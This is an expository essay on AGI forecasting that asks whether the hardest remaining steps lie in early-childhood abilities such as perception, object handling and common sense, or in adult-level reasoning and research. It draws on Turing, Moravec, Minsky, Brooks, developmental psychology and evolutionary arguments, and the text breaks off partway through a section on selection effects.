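# Where the Hardest Remaining Steps to General AI Lie: Early-Childhood Skills or Adult-Level Reasoning

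## Where the question comes from and what it asks

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that matches people across the full range of tasks. Definitions differ, chiefly on whether physical tasks count. Researchers also disagree about what machines still lack, and one long-running version of this disagreement is about the stage of life at which people acquire the missing abilities. Some researchers think the hardest remaining steps are things a small child can already do, such as seeing, moving, handling objects and knowing roughly what will happen next. Others think the hardest steps are things only trained adults do, such as original research. A third group thinks machines lack a way of learning that people use at every age.

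### Turing's child machine

The comparison between a machine and a child goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), whose paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* introduced the imitation game. A machine does well at the game if an interrogator who exchanges written messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. Turing guessed that a satisfactory player would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but he wanted a quicker method.

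As a shortcut, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and having someone teach it, instead of writing the adult mind directly. He held that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. His proposal splits the problem into two parts, the child programme and its education.

Turing did not say whether building the child machine or teaching it would be harder. He hoped that the child's brain contains "so little mechanism" that a programmer could easily write something like it, and he assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Taken literally, this means most of the work lies in the teaching. But he only hoped that the child programme would be easy to write, and he did not expect the first one to work. He described a search in which the experimenter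 builds a child machine, teaches it, sees how well it learns, then changes it and compares the results. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing also did not think the machine needed a child's body. He suspected that most of the brain's storage goes to visual impressions and only a very small fraction to the higher types of thinking, so he left vision out and based his estimate of a billion digits of storage on a game against a blind opponent. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education can succeed if teacher and pupil can communicate in some way. He was openly undecided about whether to start with an abstract activity like chess or to buy the machine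 good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things. Proudfoot (2017), in *Child machines*, notes that Turing wanted researchers to pursue both routes, and that he had also imagined the second as a humanoid robot that would "roam the countryside" and learn for itself.

So Turing's paper gives little support to either side of the current argument. He distinguished between what a child has at birth and what comes later. The current argument is about the difference between what a child can do before starting school and what an adult can do after years of schooling. A child starting school has already had several years of what Turing counted as education and experience.

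### Moravec, Minsky and Brooks

By the 1980s researchers had tried both of Turing's routes and had much better results from one than the other. Hans Moravec (1988) gave the best-known statement of this pattern in *Mind Children*, writing that it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance out of a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. Others later called this Moravec's paradox.

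Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recounts in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec rated the robots' performance well below that of a six-month-old child. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and the common-sense knowledge that goes with them.

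Those figures deserve some caution because they estimate how much computation a skill takes, not how hard it is to discover a method for it. Moravec started from the computing power he thought necessary to match the human retina and scaled it up to the whole brain. He attributed the pattern to evolution, since seeing and moving are very old skills and abstract reasoning is a new one.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had made a similar observation a few years earlier in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), where he compared how much knowledge two programs needed. James Slagle's 1961 program solved symbolic calculus problems well enough to get an A on an MIT exam, with only about 100 facts. Terry Winograd's program of around 1970 stacked and rearranged children's building blocks on command, and it needed on the order of a thousand pieces of knowledge.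 It also needed more kinds of knowledge (shapes, space, time, words, grammar) and more ways for its parts to interrupt and correct each other. Minsky concluded that expert thinking is often simpler than children's play, because an expert can get by on deep but narrow knowledge. He also claimed that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers.

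Two programs are a small sample, and Minsky qualified "often" with the footnote "but certainly not always". The count also measures the effort of writing knowledge in by hand, so it is weaker evidence about systems that acquire knowledge from data. It probably understates how much knowledge a child's skills require, because Winograd's blocks existed only in simulation and his thousand pieces of knowledge did not cover seeing or gripping anything. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert did build a robot with a real hand and camera, which took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky recalled that the project left them wondering whether even a thousand "microskills" would let a child fill a pail with sand.

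That section ends with Minsky's remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Skills that work well run without attention, so they feel simple, and people notice mainly the processes that work poorly. In another passage, reproduced on the quotations site organism.earth, he concludes that people cannot trust their offhand judgements about which of their own abilities are simple. If he is right, the feeling that calculus is hard and walking is easy is almost useless for predicting what engineers will find hard, but that doesn't mean the true order is the reverse.

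Rodney Brooks, then a roboticist at MIT, turned the pattern into a research programme. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must get its representations from the physical world through its own sensors, with no typed input. Engineers should therefore build from the bottom up. Brooks built his first robot, Allen, in layers of control. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force and steered away from obstacles. The second picked a random heading every ten seconds or so. The third looked for distant places and headed for them while the obstacle avoidance kept working. Brooks expected reasoning and expert knowledge to be "rather simple" additions once a machine could move about and sense its surroundings well enough to survive.

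He also stated the obvious reply that symbols might be the key invention, so researchers could skip the early stages and work on symbols directly. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. This answer seems weaker than he made it sound. It is evidence about which robots get around a room better, but it leaves open whether a machine needs that ability to prove theorems. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, raised roughly this objection and proposed that researchers study complete agents inside real software, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less and avoid the difficulties of physical sensing.

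### What children can do, and when

The ages below show what "early" and "late" mean here. They are round figures, and healthy children differ from them by months or, for the later entries, by years.

| Ability | Usual age |
| --- | --- |
| Object permanence: expecting a hidden object to go on existing | About 4 months, judged by where infants look; about 8 months, judged by whether they search |
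| Walking alone | About 12 months, commonly between 9 and 18 |
| First words | About 12 months |
| Rapid growth in tool use | Second year |
| Understanding that someone else can hold a false belief | About 4 years |
| Counting and simple arithmetic | From about 4 years, with written arithmetic at school |
| Formal reasoning about abstract propositions | After about 12 years |

The entries on tool use and counting follow Spelke (2013). The last comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of stages, as summarised in IBE-UNESCO's *Cognitive development*, which also reports that critics fault Piaget for underestimating infants. The two ages for object permanence show why such disputes arise, since an infant may look as if it expects the hidden toy to be there months before it will lift a cloth to get it. The age for the false-belief entry is also disputed. In the standard test, a child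 watches a puppet hide a marble and leave, sees someone move the marble, and then has to say where the puppet will look. Children usually pass at around four, but some studies of where infants look suggest an earlier grasp, and psychologists disagree about how to interpret them. When an ability appears depends a good deal on the test, and this will be true of machines too.

From here on, early-childhood capability means what most children can do by about age six without schooling, and adult-level capability means what takes schooling or years of practice. Six is a convenient cutoff because, as Elizabeth Spelke (2024) observes in *Précis of What Babies Know*, children learn their native language and acquire a commonsense understanding of places, objects and people in their first six years, with very little explicit teaching. Arithmetic falls on both sides, with counting and small sums before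 the cutoff and long division after it. Language is an early-childhood capability under this definition, so the category covers more than robotics.

Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, is also the main author of the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that infants are born with a few basic systems for representing particular kinds of things. These systems work automatically and unconsciously throughout life, and other animals share them. In *Core systems in human cognition* (2007), Kinzler and Spelke counted four, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and suggested a possible fifth. By 2024 Spelke counted six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

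Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look, because they look longer at what seems new. In one experiment that Spelke describes, she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block, until the infants lost interest. They then removed the block to show either one whole rod or two short pieces with a gap. If the rod had been still, the infants looked equally at both displays, so they apparently had no expectation about the hidden part. If the visible ends had moved together, the infants treated the rod as a single connected object. Their knowledge had limits, though. When two quite different objects took turns appearing from behind a screen, infants were no more surprised to find one object there than two. Scientific American has called the theory "bold, if still controversial", and the controversy is mostly about the claim that these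 systems are present from birth.

Common sense is wider and looser than core knowledge. It means the everyday understanding of objects, causes and people that adults assume without stating. Minsky's example was the rule that someone building a tower shouldn't take a block that is already holding it up. No one thinks to tell this to a child or a computer. Moravec described a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Buteau, in *Lessons from Marvin Minsky*, quotes Minsky's description of common sense as an "immense society of hard-earned practical ideas". It is hard-earned because people acquire it over years of learning, whereas Spelke's core knowledge systems are innate and get learning started.

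### The early, late and learning views

**The early view** is that most of the remaining difficulty lies in early-childhood skills, and that adult reasoning is a comparatively small addition once a machine has them. Brooks still defends a version of this view. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that current humanoid robots will not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of dollars that investors and technology companies are spending on their training.

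**The late view** is that most of the remaining difficulty lies in adult-level capabilities: mathematics, programming, research and managing long projects. Minsky encountered a version of it in 1982 from people who accepted that a machine might solve very hard problems but doubted that it could work out which problems to solve. Among current forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo comes close to this view. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he and colleagues published in 2025, the decisive milestones are automated programming and then automated AI research, which lead to capable robots.

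**The learning view** is that AI still lacks a learning ability people use at every age, so neither stage is itself the obstacle. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is a prominent proponent. Minsky held something similar alongside his early view. He guessed that exceptionally creative people differ from others mainly in having learned how to learn better.

A forecaster's choice between these views determines which results should change their timeline. If general AI requires both early-childhood and adult-level capability, it arrives only when the later of the two does, so faster progress on the earlier one doesn't change the date. Someone who expects machines to do original research by 2030 but not to handle objects like a five-year-old until 2045 should forecast general AI for 2045. A spectacular proof next month should barely change that forecast.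 A robot that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen should bring the date much closer, and five more years of robots failing at the job should push it back. A forecaster who expects the two capabilities in the reverse order should respond mainly to the proof. The two dates may not be independent, though, because one method might drive progress on both, or automated researchers might speed up work on robots. The kitchen result also matters much less if the definition of general AI leaves out physical tasks. For either result, someone who holds the learning view would want to know how much experience the system needed and whether it can learn the next skill on the job and keep it.

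## Choosing a definition of general AI and a measure of difficulty

Two people can agree on what machines can and can't do today and still disagree about where the hardest remaining steps lie, because they may mean different things by "general AI" or "hard". People choose both definitions before considering any evidence, often without saying so.

### Whether general AI has to act in the physical world

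Some definitions require physical action. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay, including plumbing and nursing as well as accounting. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) made this the end goal of a research roadmap in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They also turned a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak into a smaller test. A robot must get itself invited into a house it has never seen, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

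More recent work on robots sets a similar standard. *Physical AI* (2026) defines "physical AGI" as a system that acts reliably in the physical world and solves unfamiliar problems there about as well as capable people do. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) describes five levels, modelled on those for autonomous driving. They range from machines that handle isolated tasks to robots that understand physical laws and human social life in real time.

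Other definitions don't require a body. Google (2025) described AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks". Earlier, Google researchers Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, graded systems by performance and generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they held that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google DeepMind* cautions that some cognitive tasks may turn out to need a body, in which case a system could need one to meet even a purely cognitive definition.

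*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, and control of a body is a small part of one of them. The paper groups it with computer control and tool use under "action generation", which is one part of a faculty that also covers writing, speech and thought. The simplest scoring method the paper mentions combines all the results within a faculty. Under that method, a system that writes and speaks very well but can't lift a cup might still beat the median adult on that faculty.

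Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Their tests still cover many early-childhood skills, such as everyday common sense (what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?), recognising ordinary objects, spotting an implausible event in a short video, and working out what someone else believes. A screen-only definition therefore removes the argument about robots, but someone could still think early-childhood skills are the hardest remaining step because of common sense or vision.

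Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude specialised professional know-how, saying that they measure abilities well-educated people commonly have. The mathematics they include stops at calculus, and a system could score 100% without ever doing original research. Burnell and colleagues likewise compare machines with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. If the main obstacle to general AI is doing research or managing long projects, these definitions mostly leave it out.

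A widely cited forecasting question on Metaculus defines general AI by four conditions, which forecasters there expect a system to meet in the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lax, because it leaves out long-running independent work and new scientific insight. Meeting the definition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to do most remote jobs.

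Small changes in a question's wording can move forecasts by decades. 80,000 Hours describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median answer gave an even chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people. The researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079 when asked about automating all occupations. Occupations are bundles of tasks, so it's hard to see why the dates are so far apart. Perhaps some respondents imagined that people would still work as priests even if machines could do the job, or perhaps they hadn't thought carefully about either question.

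### What "hard" measures

"Hard" can refer to the calendar time until a first success, the research effort required, the computing power, the number of new ideas, or the time still remaining. The early estimates used different measures. Moravec's factor of a million measured computing power, while Minsky's count of facts and Turing's estimate of sixty people working for fifty years measured effort. Turing's estimate comes to 3,000 person-years, which six hundred people could complete in five years if the work could be divided perfectly, but research rarely can be.

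Chess ranks differently on two of the measures. Turing suggested it as a starting point in 1950, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Chess was therefore much harder by calendar time than symbolic calculus, which Slagle's program could do in 1961. It looks much easier if we count the new ideas it needed. Deep Blue's core method was to search ahead through possible moves and score the resulting positions, as the mathematician Claude Shannon had described by 1950. Much of the wait was for hardware fast enough to search deeply.

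This matters for forecasting because it is easier to predict when a shortage of computing power will end than when someone will find a missing idea. Computing power has grown fairly steadily. If it doubled every two years, Moravec's millionfold shortfall of 1991 would close after about twenty doublings, or forty years, without any new ideas about perception. A missing idea might turn up next year or in fifty years, and past trends give very little help in guessing which.

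A timeline should measure difficulty by the time remaining until AI has an ability, but that time depends on how much money and talent people will put into the problem. If investors spend heavily on robots, AI could learn to handle objects before it learns to manage long projects, even if handling objects takes more new ideas. How long an ability has already gone unsolved also depends on effort, because even an easy ability will have gone unsolved for a long time if hardly anyone has worked on it.

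Each of these measures also needs a standard of success. Adams and colleagues wanted a robot to match a ten-year-old, who could make coffee in the great majority of homes after about a week of practice. Making coffee once, in a kitchen the robot's designers chose, is much easier. Two forecasters who seem equally pessimistic about robots may give dates several years apart because one is predicting the first demonstration and the other is predicting reliable performance.

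### One pair of estimates, several dates

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks early-childhood skills need 12 more years and adult-level skills need 3. The forecaster's date for general AI then depends on whether the definition includes physical tasks and whether the adult-level skills must come after the early ones.

| | Physical tasks count | Only screen work counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
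| Adult-level skills must wait for early skills | 12 + 3 = 15 years | 15 years |
| The two proceed in parallel, with no dependence | 12 years, the longer of the two | 3 years |

Someone who counts physical tasks and assumes parallel progress will call early skills the bottleneck, while someone who counts only screen work and assumes it doesn't depend on early skills will place all the remaining difficulty at the adult level. They can agree about the 12 years and the 3 years, so arguing about the latest robot or proof won't settle their disagreement.

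Switching to a screen-only definition saves no time if adult-level work depends on all the early-childhood skills. The definition doesn't require a robot, but the work at the screen still can't be finished until those skills exist. If adult-level work needs only a child's visual understanding, and researchers can reach that in the first 4 of the 12 years, then the screen work is complete after 7 years, while the full physical version still takes 12. So anyone who offers a short timeline because robots don't count is also making an empirical assumption that adult-level work depends little or not at all on the early skills.

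The same choices determine how much a breakthrough should change the forecast. If a breakthrough cuts the adult-level estimate from 3 years to 1, the total falls from 15 years to 13 if one set of skills must be developed before the other, but stays at 12 if they can be developed in parallel. For independent screen work, the total falls from 3 years to 1. If a robotics breakthrough instead halves the early-childhood estimate from 12 years to 6, the total becomes 9 years in sequence or 6 in parallel, and the total for screen work stays at 3.

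Progress on late skills could also speed up work on early ones. Suppose machines reach adult-level skill after 3 years and then double the pace of research on robots. The remaining 9 years of work on early skills would then take 4.5, for a total of 7.5 years. Early skills would still finish last, but working on late skills may be the quickest way to bring the date forward. Because progress on one set of skills can affect the other, knowing which is harder can be a poor guide to what researchers should work on.

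### Drawing up a list of abilities from early to late

Comparing early and late abilities requires a list of them. Adams and colleagues produced one of the more careful lists, which grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They wanted a roadmap, but each research group started from something different. They settled on human development from birth to adulthood and charted it on two axes.

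One axis follows Piaget's stages, from the sensorimotor stage (birth to 2 years) to formal reasoning in adolescence. The other follows the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children get from other people. It begins with internalisation, in which a child's talking aloud gradually becomes silent thought. It then moves to what a child can do with help but not yet alone, and then to the use of a culture's tools, such as books and calculators.

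The chart shows seven milestone scenarios: learning unfamiliar video games, attending a preschool (with a robot or a simulated body), working through a school reading curriculum, understanding stories and scenes, studying in a high school class, making coffee in a stranger's house, and Nilsson's goal of doing most paid jobs. Some cover a wide area of the chart. Video games, for example, range from Pong to flight simulators.

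Adams and colleagues chose not to set an order in which machines should acquire the abilities. Developmental robotics and deep learning usually began with perception and movement, while researchers who favoured logic began with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one camp. Adams and colleagues also let researchers postpone the low-level skills. In the high school scenario, hidden human staff could recognise speech and gestures for the machine. This was a practical way to let groups work at the same time, but it assumes that what the machine learns without those skills will still be useful once it has them.

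*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a system first on general abilities that children develop between birth and age 6, then on specialised fields such as mathematics, and finally on practical use in the real world. The first phase gives the system a "cognitive age". For this phase, the team built eight tasks in a simulated home, including packing a suitcase, tidying a desk and solving puzzles, all at the level of a child of 5 or 6. People can do the same tasks in virtual reality, which allows a direct comparison between them and the system.

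They tested four models (GPT-4o, Claude-3.5, Qwen and Doubao), running each task 10 to 15 times. The models scored close to 30 out of 100 on simple tasks such as understanding what a button does. They did better on tasks that relied on language, such as choosing a gift, but badly on puzzles and on cleaning a room. These models were already old when the article appeared, so we can infer little from the scores about what current systems can do.

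Peng and colleagues want developers to reach a threshold of general competence before they specialise, though they also expect progress in specialised fields to improve general ability. The test doesn't show that this advice is right. A system could prove new theorems and still have a cognitive age of 3, and the low age would not be evidence that the theorems came too early or had no basis.

The tasks in the table below come mostly from these two projects. The table shows that "early" and "physical" tasks are not always the same, though the two are easy to confuse.

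| Task | When people usually manage it | Needs a body? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say where Sam will look for a ball that Ben moved while Sam was away | About age 4 | No |
| Tidy a desk | Age 5 to 6 | Yes, though a simulated one may do |
| Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | About age 10 | Yes |
| Work through a textbook from simple to advanced problems | School years | No |
| Do most of the jobs that people are paid for | Adulthood | For many of the jobs |

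Coffee-making falls after the age-six cutoff, even though people often cite it as something simple that robots can't do. It combines early abilities, such as picking up a cup and understanding a pointed finger, with planning and experience that come later. A useful list would break such tasks into parts and give the age at which children acquire each one, along with the test used to establish that age. It should also record whether each ability needs a body and whether it needs schooling. The list shouldn't assume the order in which machines acquire these abilities, because the comparison is meant to determine that order.

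### Tests that are easier than the ability they stand for

Thinking and common sense are hard to score, so researchers score a proxy instead. Chess was once a proxy for thinking. It had fixed rules and a clear result, and it seemed to take intelligence in people. Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but as Adams and colleagues point out, it couldn't apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Chess had turned out to be easier for a machine than the thinking it stood for, which is an example of the proxy problem.

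Programs can do well on a test by using methods its designers tried to rule out. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The test was meant to be one that a program couldn't pass by collecting statistics from large amounts of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better on it than anyone had anticipated. Those programs may have acquired some common sense from the text, but the score alone can't show whether they did.

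Longer lists of tests help less than one might hope, because a developer can write a separate narrow program for each task and bundle them together. Adams and colleagues suggest broad families of tasks in settings the developers haven't seen, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test questions, independent checking and several formats for each ability. The coffee test is useful here because nobody can program the movements for every kitchen in advance.

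The proxy problem probably exaggerates machines' abilities more at the adult level than at the early one. Schools and professions have written thousands of exams for adults, and these work because a person who passes a calculus exam can also read social cues, remember last week and notice when a question makes no sense. Examiners never had to test for these other abilities, and a machine may pass the exam without them. Tests of early abilities have a similar problem when a quiz about pictures of objects stands in for handling the objects, because a model can do well on the quiz without being able to pick anything up.

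A test can also be harder than the ability it is meant to measure. Peng and colleagues had to add modules for seeing and acting to their four models before the models could do anything in the simulated home. A model that failed to finish a puzzle may not have understood how the pieces fit, or it may have understood but had no good way to move them. The total score doesn't distinguish between these two cases, and only the first is a failure to understand what a five-year-old understands.

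## Estimating difficulty from evolution

Moravec's comparisons were based on what programs could do by the 1980s, so they go out of date. He also argued that the pattern should last because natural selection has had far longer to improve some human abilities than others. If his argument is sound, forecasters can estimate how hard an ability will be to build before engineers have made much progress on it.

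### Moravec's argument from age

*Mind Children* argues, roughly, that perception and movement should be harder to reproduce in machines than abstract thought because they are much older. Moravec reasoned that natural selection improves a skill by keeping small changes that help animals survive and breed, so older skills have usually accumulated more improvements for engineers to match. He credited the sensory and motor parts of the brain with "a billion years of experience" and guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people find abstract thought hard only because they have had so little time to get good at it.

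A billion years is generous, since nervous systems appeared only about 600 million years ago. The table treats that period as the whole.

| Development | Approximate age | Share of the time since the first nervous systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First nervous systems | 600 million years | 100% |
| First vertebrates | 500 million years | 83% |
| Basic plan of the neocortex, the outer layer of mammals' brains | 100 million years | 17% |
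| Split between the human and chimpanzee lines | 6 million years | 1% |
| *Homo sapiens*, and perhaps language | 300,000 years | 0.05% |
| Abstract thought, by Moravec's guess | Under 100,000 years | Under 0.02% |
| Writing | 5,000 years | Under 0.001% |

The dates for vertebrates, the neocortex and our species come from *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019). The date of the chimpanzee split comes from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). The date for language is the least certain, because speech leaves no fossils.

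Zador concluded from these timescales that the gap between a mouse and a person might be much smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and a mouse. He therefore proposed mouse-level intelligence as the next goal, after which he thought language and reason might be relatively easy to add.

The table divides abilities differently from a cutoff at age six. Children master their native language before school, but language may have existed for only 0.05% of the period. Moravec's claim that recent abilities are easier therefore implies that language should be one of the easier early-childhood capabilities, and fluent chatbots did arrive before capable household robots. This order fits Zador's plan less well, because engineers achieved fluent language without first building anything like a mouse.

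Mathematics and programming are too recent for natural selection to have shaped them much, which Moravec would take as a sign that they need no elaborate machinery. But people with essentially modern brains took many thousands of years to invent algebra and calculus, and the age of a genetic adaptation does not account for that cultural work. A machine trained on books gets the results without repeating the work. The dates in the table are almost no help in estimating how hard it is to add to those results.

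A long history of selection also doesn't necessarily make a skill hard to engineer. Object recognition is ancient and useful, yet computers improved at it dramatically around 2012. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind this breakthrough in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared. They still needed graphics processors and the idea of using them. The example shows that computers can improve quickly at a very old skill once the hardware is available, although naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of what a toddler's vision does.

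### Erdil's refinement: old and valuable

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the AI research organisation Epoch AI, accepted the general idea in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) but thought a skill's evolutionary age was not enough to predict its difficulty. Erdil gave communication as a counterexample. Animals have communicated for a very long time, so if age determined difficulty, communication should have been one of the last things machines got good at. Yet computers exchange information with each other vastly faster than people do.

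Erdil starts with the size of the genome. The brain has around 100 billion neurons joined by 100 trillion synapses. Storing the strength of each synapse in eight bits would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, for a total of 750 megabytes. Erdil puts the total at 400 megabytes, but by either figure the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to store the strength of every synapse. He concludes that it can specify only general features, such as the brain's layout, its learning procedure and some basic instincts. In machine-learning terms, evolution designed the network and its training method, and each person's brain does the training during life.

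Erdil next asks why people still outperform AI at anything. He attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. Current systems use at least as much computing power as a brain and far more data, so the brain's advantage must come from better algorithms for some tasks. Natural selection is slow, and even antibiotic resistance in laboratory bacteria can take hundreds of generations to spread. He therefore expects the brain to have highly optimised algorithms only for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction.

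Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new. Communication is old, but Erdil thinks it was under little pressure, because a good communicator gains little when everyone else in the species is bad at it. This may understate the pressure, since many animals benefit from warning their relatives about predators. The explanation also exposes a weakness in the second condition, because if a skill turns out to be easy for machines, someone can always decide afterwards that it was not very valuable to our ancestors.

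Erdil proposes judging how heavily evolution has optimised a trait by how much people differ in it, a measure that doesn't depend on how well machines do. Strong selection should leave little variation between people. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's for genetic reasons, but he thinks one person could easily be ten times as productive in mathematical research as another. He argues that the larger the gap between the median person and the best at equal training time, the earlier machines should manage the task. This reverses the usual ranking, because people judge a task by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, and so call walking easy and chess hard. Erdil therefore expects machines to automate research and software before plumbing and surgery.

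Readers debated the claim about variation when the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One replied to Erdil that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Another answered that gymnastics is not an ancient skill, whereas walking and running are. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time as the best players would still lose to them.

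This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the walker only has to finish while the chess player has to win. The two gaps also have no obvious common unit, and changing the unit can change which one is larger. Variation can also be low because a task is so easy that nearly everyone does it perfectly. Nearly every adult can add two and three, for example, but this doesn't suggest that natural selection has spent millions of years perfecting addition. So variation is weak evidence, and Erdil treats it as one signal among many.

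### What the small genome does and doesn't rule out

Five years earlier, Zador used the same fact about the genome, which he calls the genomic bottleneck, to reach nearly the opposite conclusion about learning. He argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador proposes that the genome holds compact rules for wiring a brain, and that this wiring lets an animal act well at birth or learn very quickly afterwards.

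Both conclusions fit the same arithmetic. The genome cannot hold an arbitrary list of 100 trillion numbers, but a short rule can generate an enormous number of connections if they follow a pattern. How much useful behaviour can pass through this bottleneck is an empirical question. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, turned it into a problem about artificial networks so that they could test their ideas quantitatively.

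The disagreement affects where the difficulty lies. If a toddler's skills come mostly from innate wiring, engineers who want a robot with those skills must discover an equivalent or make up for it with data. If the genome mostly supplies a good learning procedure, mathematicians presumably use that procedure too, since they learn with the same brain. Abstract thought would then depend on machinery as old as vision, and its recent appearance would be a poor reason to call it easy, which would favour the learning view. Erdil avoids this result by supposing that the brain runs several algorithms, only some of them better than AI's, but he has little direct evidence about which ones people use to reason.

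The effects of evolution and data are also hard to separate in Erdil's argument. He says that AI should master tasks earlier if evolution selected little for them and if AI can train on much more data than a person sees. Language and programming meet both conditions, with the internet supplying plenty of text and code. There is no comparable store of data on what hands feel when they grip a cup. Robots' slow progress so far may be because evolution has given people superb algorithms for handling objects, or because robots have had too little practice. Training robots on a very large collection of touch and movement data would help distinguish the two explanations. If they still failed at simple handling, Erdil's evolutionary explanation would seem much more likely.

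### How much computing a childhood takes

Erdil also estimates how much computation it takes to train a human brain. He treats each firing of a synapse as one arithmetic operation. With 10¹⁴ synapses that each fire between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person lives for about 10⁹ seconds before the age of 30, so the total is:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

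The upper rate agrees with an estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 1999, he put the brain's speed at around 10¹⁶ operations a second and combined this with the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI in 2029, as Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts.

The first two years of life last about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 6% of the total. Although a one- or two-year-old already has many of the skills that Moravec thought hardest, this figure doesn't show that those skills are easy or that most of the difficulty comes later. It is two years divided by about thirty, and it assumes that an infant's brain works at the same rate as an adult's. Nor is the remaining 94% all adult-level learning, since adults keep looking at things and walking around.

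More importantly, the estimate covers only the computation needed to run a learning procedure that already exists. Evolution had to find that procedure, which took far more computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems from a billion years of evolution within one year would require a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Even at the low end, that comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year, which is 30 trillion times Erdil's highest figure for a human upbringing. Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, perhaps reducing the computation by 5 or by 25 orders of magnitude, but they say they have no good basis for choosing between those figures.

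The 6% figure is also ambiguous. Infants may learn to see and grasp with so little computation because these skills are simple, or because infants learn in an exceptionally efficient way that engineers will struggle to copy.

### Clever animals in separate lines

The arguments so far have taken evolution's timetable at face value, which Shulman and Bostrom question. They examine the optimistic argument that because a blind process produced human intelligence, clever engineers should manage it before long. This argument is vulnerable to a selection effect. Even if intelligence were so unlikely that it arose on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. People therefore can't infer from their own evolution whether it was likely or extremely lucky.

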